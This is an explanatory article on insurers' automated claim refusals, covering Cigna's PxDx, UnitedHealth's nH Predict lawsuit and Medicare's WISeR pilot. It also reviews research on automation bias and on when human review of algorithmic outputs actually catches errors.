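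Insurers have good reasons to check, since some treatments do no good, some do harm, and everyone's premiums pay for them. The US government relies on such checks in Medicare Advantage, where private companies insure people who qualify for Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that Congress expected these plans to control costs better than the government could. But the government pays the companies a fixed amount for each member, so they also gain when they refuse care that a patient needs.

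### Cigna: fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. For many tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars, it uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A bill from a clinic carries one code for what the doctor did and another for the patient's condition. Cigna keeps a list of the conditions it thinks justify each procedure. If the two codes match, the software approves the claim. If they don't, it marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims.

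ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that the medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records, according to former employees. One of those employees, a doctor, said a batch of 50 took only ten seconds. ProPublica also used internal records that it reviewed with The Capitol Forum, another news organisation.

Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each, which is little time to open a file and read the notes, would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Three doctors signed about 264,000 of the refusals over what seems to be the same period. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases,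 so a doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these doctors were gates, because no refusal took effect without a signature. The figures count only refusals, so they don't give an override rate. But a doctor who sees no patient records has little basis for an override.

### Why Cigna began refusing claims it used to pay

Refusing a claim on medical grounds used to require a nurse to screen it and a doctor to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than refusing the claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system let Cigna refuse such claims cheaply and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

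In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the files. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a refusal. If each refusal had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. Signing the refusals in batches made them nearly free. Cigna conceded in a presentation that the refusals would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test to the list.

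Cigna paid for the test before the change and refused thousands of claims for it afterwards, in both cases without anyone judging the individual case. Officials therefore in effect decided those 17,800 claims when they changed the list. PxDx's influence on each claim is close to 1, but people wrote the rule and could see roughly what it would do.

A fixed rule has some advantages over a tired reviewer. It treats claims with the same codes the same way and pays matching claims quickly, and an official who finds a mistake in the list can correct it for everyone. It works badly when the codes don't show the reason for a test.

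Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors use a blood test to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

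Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx does not stop anyone from getting care because it operates after treatment. That is true of the test the patient has already had, but a patient who has just paid $350 may hesitate to have another.

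Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and describes it as a simple way of sorting codes. In computing, however, any fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm. PxDx does not learn from data or make predictions, so it is not AI in the sense that a language model is. The patient's claim still succeeds or fails on the code match, whatever PxDx is called.

The more important dispute is whether PxDx checks coding or medical need. Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason and carried a medical director's signature. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

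In March 2025 a federal court in California let part of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit brought by patients, go ahead. Some of the patients' plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge accepted that using PxDx could plausibly conflict with that wording. Cigna could reply that its doctors exercise their judgement when they approve the list, but that is a judgement about a kind of patient, and a member might reasonably read the plan as promising a judgement about their own case. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the terms of the plans. In October 2026 the patients sought to represent a class of about 3 million people.

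### UnitedHealth: a forecast of when the patient will leave

UnitedHealth's disputed tool, nH Predict, makes predictions during treatment. It belongs to the company's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for people in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. Many of these patients go to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. nH Predict draws on past patients' stays to estimate how long someone will remain there, how much therapy they will have, where they will go afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital.

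According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. About 1,500 of them handle continued stays. They collect records from the facility and can approve more days but not refuse them. If a coordinator can't tell whether the stay is still medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director. Only these doctors, about 122 in all, can refuse more days.

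The medical director then applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's clinical information. Among other things, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, and only a nursing facility can practically provide it. Someone who needs therapy twice a week, or who could get it at home, does not qualify. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

UnitedHealth says its doctors don't rely on nH Predict when they refuse cover. It says coordinators use the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help choose the date of the next review, though the coordinator has the final say on the schedule.

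| | PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | A match or mismatch between two codes | An estimated length of stay, with other forecasts |
| When the insurer uses it | After treatment | During a stay in a nursing facility |
| What the doctor looks at before refusing | No patient records, according to former employees | The patient's clinical information, according to the company |
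| How the output could settle the outcome | The doctor signs whatever the software marks | It affects when staff review the case and what date they work towards |

If UnitedHealth's account is right, its doctors do far more than Cigna's did, but the forecast still plays a part in the steps that bring a case to a doctor.

### Whether the date of a review can change its result

Suppose a patient will need 28 days of care. The coordinator holds the first review on the predicted day of discharge and another every three days after that. At each review, there is a 5% chance that the insurer ends cover while the patient still qualifies.

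**Chance of a wrongful refusal = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

Here e is the chance of a mistake at each review and n is the number of reviews before the patient recovers.

| Predicted stay | Days on which reviews fall | Chance of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 | 23% |
| 20 days | 20, 23, 26 | 14% |
| 26 days | 26 | 5% |

The patient's health is the same in every row. Changing the forecast from 26 days to 14 raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by about 18 percentage points, even if the doctor never sees the prediction, so the influence of the output is 0.18. UnitedHealth could therefore be telling the truth when it says that only doctors refuse care and that they do so without the tool.

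In the example, each review is a new, independent chance of error. In practice, a doctor who thinks a patient qualifies on day 14 will probably still think so on day 17, so extra reviews add less risk. The date would still matter, because the patient loses two weeks of cover if the mistake is made on day 14 and two days if it is made on day 26.

There is also a good reason to time reviews by forecast. If another patient recovers on day 15, a review on day 17 ends the payments nine days sooner than a review on day 26. The insurer saves money, and the patient may be glad to go home. A forecast can also help doctors focus on the stays most likely to be no longer needed. But it puts patients at a disadvantage if they recover more slowly than others with similar records.

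UnitedHealth says its periodic reviews are consistent with Medicare's rules. To be paid, nursing facilities must assess their patients on a schedule, starting no later than the eighth day. That explains the need for regular reviews, but the rules don't link the review dates to a prediction.

The forecast can also affect the stay through discharge planning. If a coordinator has arranged home care for day 14 and told the family to expect the patient that day, a doctor's request for another week disrupts a plan that other people have already acted on. The same planning can spare a patient a long wait in the facility while a wheelchair ramp is installed. The effect of this planning on refusals is hard to judge from a written policy.

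naviHealth's records could show how strong these effects are. They should contain each patient's forecast, the dates of the reviews and the results. It would not be enough to find that refusals cluster around the predicted day, because an accurate forecast would produce the same cluster. Researchers would need patients in similar health who received different forecasts, perhaps because naviHealth had updated the software between their stays.

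UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, and that naviHealth never used it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. As another test of the tool's effect, a researcher could compare how refusals of nursing-facility requests changed after May 2023 with how refusals for those hospitals changed over the same period.

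### Staff targets tied to the prediction

A forecast has much more influence if managers judge staff by how closely patients' stays match it. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the software predicted.

One per cent of a 14-day stay is less than three and a half hours, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, or 300 days in all. The target allows three extra days in total. If one patient needs ten more days than predicted, the others have to leave a combined seven days early to meet it. The coordinator can approve the ten days and cannot refuse anyone, but now has a reason to send borderline cases to a doctor sooner.

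A target like this would also make the software look more accurate than it is, because staff would be working to make stays match its forecasts. If the developer then trains the next version on those records, it will learn from discharges that the software's own predictions helped to cause. The Dutch benefits office faced a similar risk when it used a score to choose which files to check.

Patients who sued UnitedHealth go beyond the reported target, alleging that naviHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from the software's recommendations (Morbey, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*). The company denied this again in September 2026 (UnitedHealth Group, 2026, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*). It has also offered documents to show that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests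 they approved or refused. That would answer a claim that it paid doctors to refuse requests, but the target STAT described was for length of stay, which coordinators also affect.

### What the lawsuit against UnitedHealth can settle

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the estate of Gene Lokken and several other patients or their families are trying to bring a class action. Lokken, a member of one of the company's Medicare Advantage plans, went into hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. According to Morbey, who represents the patients, UnitedHealth covered the care that followed for about 19 days, then stopped. The family kept paying for the care, BenefitsPRO (2023) reported.

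The patients' accounts are similar. Morbey lists refusals after about 8, 10, 13 and 14 days. One patient, Frank Perry, lost cover during four stays, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. The pattern fits the patients' theory, but lawyers choose plaintiffs who have had refusals, so these cases can't show how often refusals happen or what caused them. UnitedHealth disputes some of the details. It says its records show that it approved a rehabilitation care request for Perry that the complaint lists as refused.

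In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two survived: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. The plan documents say that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether Lokken should have had more days in the nursing facility.

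This limits what other patients could learn from a judgment. UnitedHealth could win by showing that doctors made every refusal, even if the software affected which cases reached them and when, and a ruling for the patients would not require proof that any refusal was medically wrong.

In a dispute over evidence, UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse care. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found that documents about the coordinators were directly relevant. Elkins told the company to hand over the coordinators' performance and incentive records going back to November 2017, but not every employee's disciplinary file.

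UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It must disclose the savings on post-hospital care that it projected when it bought naviHealth in 2020, and its internal AI board's reviews of the tool. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool.

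The patients may not need the source code much, because they can study a forecast's influence by comparing forecasts with outcomes. They could be hurt more by Elkins's ruling that policies at rehabilitation and long-term hospitals were irrelevant because naviHealth did not use the tool there. That ruling is sensible for a contract claim, but those hospitals are also the natural comparison group for separating the tool's effect from a general tightening of the rules.

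The latest dispute is over damages. The patients' main theory, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by clinicians and did not provide them. On that theory, even a member whose refusal was medically correct lost money. UnitedHealth wants to reply with the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator. The patients answer that their complaint is about a missing service, not the price. Elkins allowed the company to add the defence on 1 September 2026, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

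Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may slip, because Elkins responded to the new defence by extending one deadline and asking for proposals on the others. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

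### The "90% error rate" and the "16 times"

Two figures appear again and again in discussions of AI and insurance refusals, and neither measures how often an AI tool is wrong.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) begins by alleging that UnitedHealth knows its model has a "90% error rate". BenefitsPRO traced the number to appeals, where the original complaint said that federal administrative law judges reverse about 90% of the refusals patients bring to them. These judges hear only cases that patients lost at earlier stages and chose to keep appealing, so the figure is an overturn rate for a small and unusual group.

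Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 20 of the patients get as far as a judge, and the judge reverses 18 of the refusals. The overturn rate is 90%, but the share of all 10,000 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody has checked the other 9,980. Checking them all would measure how often the refusals were wrong, but not the accuracy of nH Predict, which depends on how long patients would have needed to stay if nobody had acted on the forecast.

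When UnitedHealth's lawyers asked for the basis of the allegation, the patients' lawyers cited STAT's reporting, three former naviHealth employees, a Senate investigation and conversations with more than 150 people who believed the tool had affected their claims. They cited no test of the model's predictions, and said they had not yet had the chance to get evidence from the company. UnitedHealth denied the allegation again in September 2026.

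The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, attributes a similar figure to the health research organisation KFF's study of refusals in 2021. That study covered plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, where appeals are much rarer than in Medicare Advantage.

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that in 2022 the insurer Humana refused prior authorisation for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate. The figure compares kinds of care, but people often repeat it as if AI tools refused care 16 times as often as human reviewers.

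Care after a hospital stay is expensive and the need for it is often a matter of judgement, so insurers would probably refuse it more often than other care even without software. An insurer that approves nearly all its routine requests will also have a very low overall refusal rate, which makes the multiple large. At UnitedHealth the same comparison gave a multiple of about three, although according to the lawsuit both companies used nH Predict. If the multiple measured the tool's effect, the two numbers should have been closer.

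More usefully, the Senate report shows that UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, as Morbey notes. The tool is only one possible explanation for this large rise. naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and brought its own staff and procedures along with the software. The totals also cover kinds of care for which, the company says, naviHealth did not use nH Predict.

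In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth mentions three of the other tools that the Senate investigators looked at, including a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging refusals that patients were likely to appeal. Depending on managers' instructions, an insurer's staff could use such a list to recheck doubtful refusals before they go out, or to refuse more freely when they expect no appeal.

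### Medicare's pilot: contractors paid from the savings

The incentive to refuse is more direct in a government-run pilot. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays clinics and hospitals without a private insurer in between, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing it in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model applies to selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

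Private technology companies use AI and other software to review the requests. Under CMS rules, only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria, so the software may speed up an approval but may not refuse a request on its own. A clinic that doesn't ask in advance faces a review after the treatment and before payment. A clinic can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes.

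CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, and adjusts the payment for performance on measures such as the speed of its decisions. Suppose the share is 10% and a procedure costs Medicare $10,000. The company then earns $1,000 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval, so it has a financial reason to refuse requests its clinicians are unsure about. A clinician on a fixed salary may never think about this, but the company chooses the software, sets its thresholds and decides how many cases each clinician handles in a day.

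The right to resubmit weakens the incentive. If the clinic sends better records and Medicare then pays for the procedure, the company hasn't prevented any spending. It earns money only from refusals that clinics and patients accept. Some clinics will give up because the procedure was a bad idea, and others because they don't have enough staff to handle the paperwork.

Savings alone can't show whether WISeR works. A contractor that stopped only useless operations and one that refused requests at random would both reduce spending. To tell them apart, CMS could ask outside doctors to decide a random sample of approved and refused requests without showing them the contractor's decisions. It could also check how many patients with a refused request had the procedure later, and how the others fared without it.

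## Human review: when a reviewer's approval is a real check

In Medicare's pilot, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. This rule protects patients only if the clinician catches the software's mistakes. Researchers can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by giving them deliberately wrong or biased advice and counting how often they follow it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally well qualified. Two had names and club memberships suggesting they were white, and the other two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so anyone who read the CVs properly chose two people from one group and one from the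 other.

Participants screened applicants for the first job without help. For the other three jobs, they saw simulated AI recommendations that favoured one group strongly, moderately or not at all. The moderate bias copied the bias the researchers had measured in three language models. The table shows the estimated chance that a shortlist contained more white applicants than others.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
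|---|---|---|
| Both white applicants and neither of the others | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly the other applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Neither white applicant and both of the others | 9% | 14% |
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |

Between the two extreme settings, the influence of the output was 0.81 for the well-paid jobs and 0.71 for the low-paid ones. People working without the software showed no significant preference for either group, so the bias in the shortlists made with it came from the software.

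Because the four good applicants were nearly equal, participants could follow the AI on any one job without choosing a noticeably worse applicant. The experiment therefore can't show that people would accept a weak applicant over a strong one, but it does show that reviewers may fail to remove a bias that appears only across many decisions, each of which looks reasonable. The participants came from an online panel and were not chosen for their recruiting experience, though those who had hired people before were no better at resisting the bias. They were working fast. In 15% of the screenings, somebody chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, and Wilson and colleagues left those screenings out.

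Distrust of the AI gave only partial protection. Participants who said its recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average when it favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs and other applicants for low-paid ones, but by 49 points when it favoured the reverse. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it matches a stereotype they already know.

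### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct an output only if they have information beyond it, enough time, the competence to judge the case, and the authority to depart from the recommendation without penalty. For example, a doctor who has an hour to review a claim but no patient file can only guess. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar account, in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right motivation. An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, however strong the others are.

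**Information.** Cigna's medical directors reportedly did not have patient records to look at. The case is harder when a reviewer has plenty to read but the tool chose all of it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

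In 48 of those decisions the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have read the sources more generously. Still, a citation the software selects is part of its output, and reading it is a weaker check than consulting a textbook or examining the patient.

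Explanations have the same weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

**Time.** Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent far less time on each claim.

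Extra time alone may not stop people from deferring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, while in 29 the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently.

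**Competence.** Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in 1999 Skitka and colleagues showed that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained the effect by how people divide their attention. In a medical study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a machine's false reading of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

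Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI tool's mistakes, but not enough to make their approval a real check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

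Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half could get error-free suggestions, and the others could get suggestions containing serious planted errors. About 70% consulted it, and the doctors exposed to the errors reasoned significantly worse, NEJM Clinician reports. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have compared.

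Using the tool can also weaken reviewers' skills. Several recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed described losing skills as AI took over parts of their work, and the effect seemed worst among junior staff. An employer that automates the first sift removes the work that would have taught its future reviewers to judge CVs.

**Authority.** A reviewer may have the formal right to reject an output but not feel free to do so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, decision software for caseworkers, who have the final say according to a public register of algorithms. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may think the software simply applies the law, and managers may tell them so. The study describes how the arrangement could fail but does not measure how often caseworkers defer to the software. Supervisors limited US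 immigration officers' authority more directly, by overruling their release orders.

**No penalty.** *Data Governance* argues that reviewers' careers must not suffer for overriding when their throughput is measured. Lost time can be a penalty, even without a reprimand. A reviewer who must finish 30 cases an hour has two minutes for each, and if rejecting an output means ten minutes of writing, one override uses up the time for five cases. Cigna's monthly speed scorecards and the length-of-stay targets reported at naviHealth similarly put pressure on staff. A reviewer who rejects good advice may also take the blame alone.

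The medical experiments provide little evidence about this last condition, because no participant risked losing a bonus. The experiments also didn't include insurance reviewers, who may face more pressure than doctors answering questions for a study.

### What a low override rate can mean

Even when all the conditions hold, reviewers will approve nearly everything if the tool is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for reading lung tissue in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. A pathologist who caught every mistake and made none would have overridden it only 2.3% of the time. The pathologists were less accurate with the AI in 32 readings, and in 12 of these they had adopted a wrong prediction. Those 12 are a tenth of the software's mistakes, so the pathologists did much better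 than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

An override rate of 2.3% could equally come from a reviewer who clicks "approve" and occasionally clicks the wrong button. The useful figure is the share of the tool's mistakes that the reviewer stops:

**Catch rate = wrong outputs the reviewer rejects ÷ all wrong outputs**

Planting errors is the most direct way to estimate what share of wrong refusals reviewers catch. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and the reviewers reject 30 of them. The insurer also mixes in 100 closed files whose refusals it already knows were wrong, and the reviewers reject 60 of those. Their catch rate is 60%, so if their 30 real rejections were all justified, the software probably made about 50 real mistakes and the reviewers missed 20. With only 100 planted files, the number of real mistakes could plausibly be between 43 and 60.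 At ten minutes a file, the test adds about 17 hours to the 167 hours spent reviewing the real files.

The insurer must keep the planted refusals from reaching patients, and they should be about as hard to spot as real mistakes. Their frequency also matters, because people who see a mistake every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a week. Experiments usually make the AI wrong far more often than a good deployed tool would be.

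Having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's output makes it possible to tell agreement from deference, as it did in Chanda's study. A deployer can avoid most of the extra work by doing this for only a sample of cases. Fifty cases a month at 15 minutes each take 12.5 hours.

The third test is to withhold the tool's output at random, as in the Dane County trial, and measure what the tool changes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics in which only some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of clinical notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not copying the reports, although a comparison of notes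 could miss changes in a few cases.

Withholding the tool's output takes reviewers little time, but people in the group without it lose any benefit the tool brings. A deployer also has to repeat any of these tests, because a result from the first month may not hold in the second year. *Data Governance* cites research showing that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their old habits.

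### What the remedies achieve

Some evidence suggests that warning reviewers about particular cases helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

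A doctor can read a coloured light in seconds, but the hospital has to run three more models on every case. The danger is that if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong answer, and a doctor might trust it as readily as Chanda's doctors trusted a citation.

Wilson and colleagues had half of their participants take a five-minute test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs, and the other half take it afterwards. Those who took it first chose applicants who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is worth studying further but does not yet justify adopting the test.

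Changing the reviewer's job may matter more over the long run, but the evidence so far concerns how reviewers feel. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, each reviewing at least five a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked being able to share examples with one another. Neither change removed their doubt about whether their work mattered, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

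The tutors' complaint suggests that an insurer could use records it already has to tell reviewers which of the refusals they approved were later overturned. That would take minutes per case and give reviewers a reason to check more carefully, although it would cover only refusals that patients appealed.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial tools without fixing them, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the reviewer, and both the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility. The Ford School's *Green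 describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) illustrates the first flaw with a quote that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Before an agency used a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review and reject the justification before the agency went ahead. An agency that could not show that its caseworkers catch errors would have to change the workflow or do without the tool.

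The best evidence that people sometimes review a tool's output well is the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report of possible maltreatment and could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. They consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions but did not follow it mechanically, and the number of investigations stayed the same. The February 2026 version of the study estimates that children's injury admissions fell by 21%, which is still a large drop, though smaller than the earlier estimate of 29%.

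This counts against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's proposal. The county knew its workers used the score well because it had allowed a randomised trial, the sort of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Cigna, Uber and UnitedHealth have all answered critics by pointing to human reviewers, as Green would expect. But nobody has shown that these companies would have given up their software if no rule had mentioned human review. A requirement for human review can also work against the deployer. The Amsterdam court could find Uber's review symbolic only because the law attached consequences to the lack of a real one.

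Institutional review can become a formality too. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed its own fraud tools and, according to Big Brother Watch, kept introducing them after finding bias. Green's proposal guards against this by letting the public refuse approval, so it depends on agencies publishing assessments that the public can understand. Wilson and colleagues, whose results support Green's first point, still want to keep people in hiring decisions because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral judgement. They recommend testing the person and the software together, and such tests could easily form part of the justification Green asks for.

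### When the reviewer is less accurate than the tool

The opposite objection is that reviewers reject too much. If a tool is usually right, frequently overriding it will harm some of the people the review is meant to protect. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects.

**Review reduces errors only if e × c > (1 − e) × w**

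The table shows the results when one reviewer checks 1,000 cases with three tools. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones.

| Tool's error rate | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 80 fewer errors |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 15 fewer errors |
| 4% | 24 | 48 | 24 more errors |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, and becomes a liability only because the tool has improved.

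Medical trials suggest that doctors using an AI may do no better than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 had better answers available but mostly failed to use them. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not outperform the AI alone.

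Chanda's study had a similar result. Its counts imply that the AI's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), against 82.6% for the doctors who had seen them, so always accepting the AI's answers would have produced fewer errors than having doctors review them. But these were exam-style questions. On open-ended questions drawn from new case reports, the version of the AI built on the same family of model scored 62%. Newer models would probably widen the AI's lead over reviewing doctors on written cases.

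A doctor reviewing a written case can add only judgement, because the case already contains every fact its author thought relevant. Social workers in the child-protection trial knew more than the tool, because its score used past welfare records and they also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child now. Grimon and Mills could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They found that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself, and that forcing investigations of high-scoring families would probably not have helped. The workers' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in the family's circumstances that its inputs did not cover.

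Whether a reviewer's approval is a real check therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer has information the software lacked. A doctor who looks at the same two billing codes as the software can only repeat its answer or add mistakes, but one who calls the nursing facility may learn that the patient fell yesterday, which the admission records could not show.

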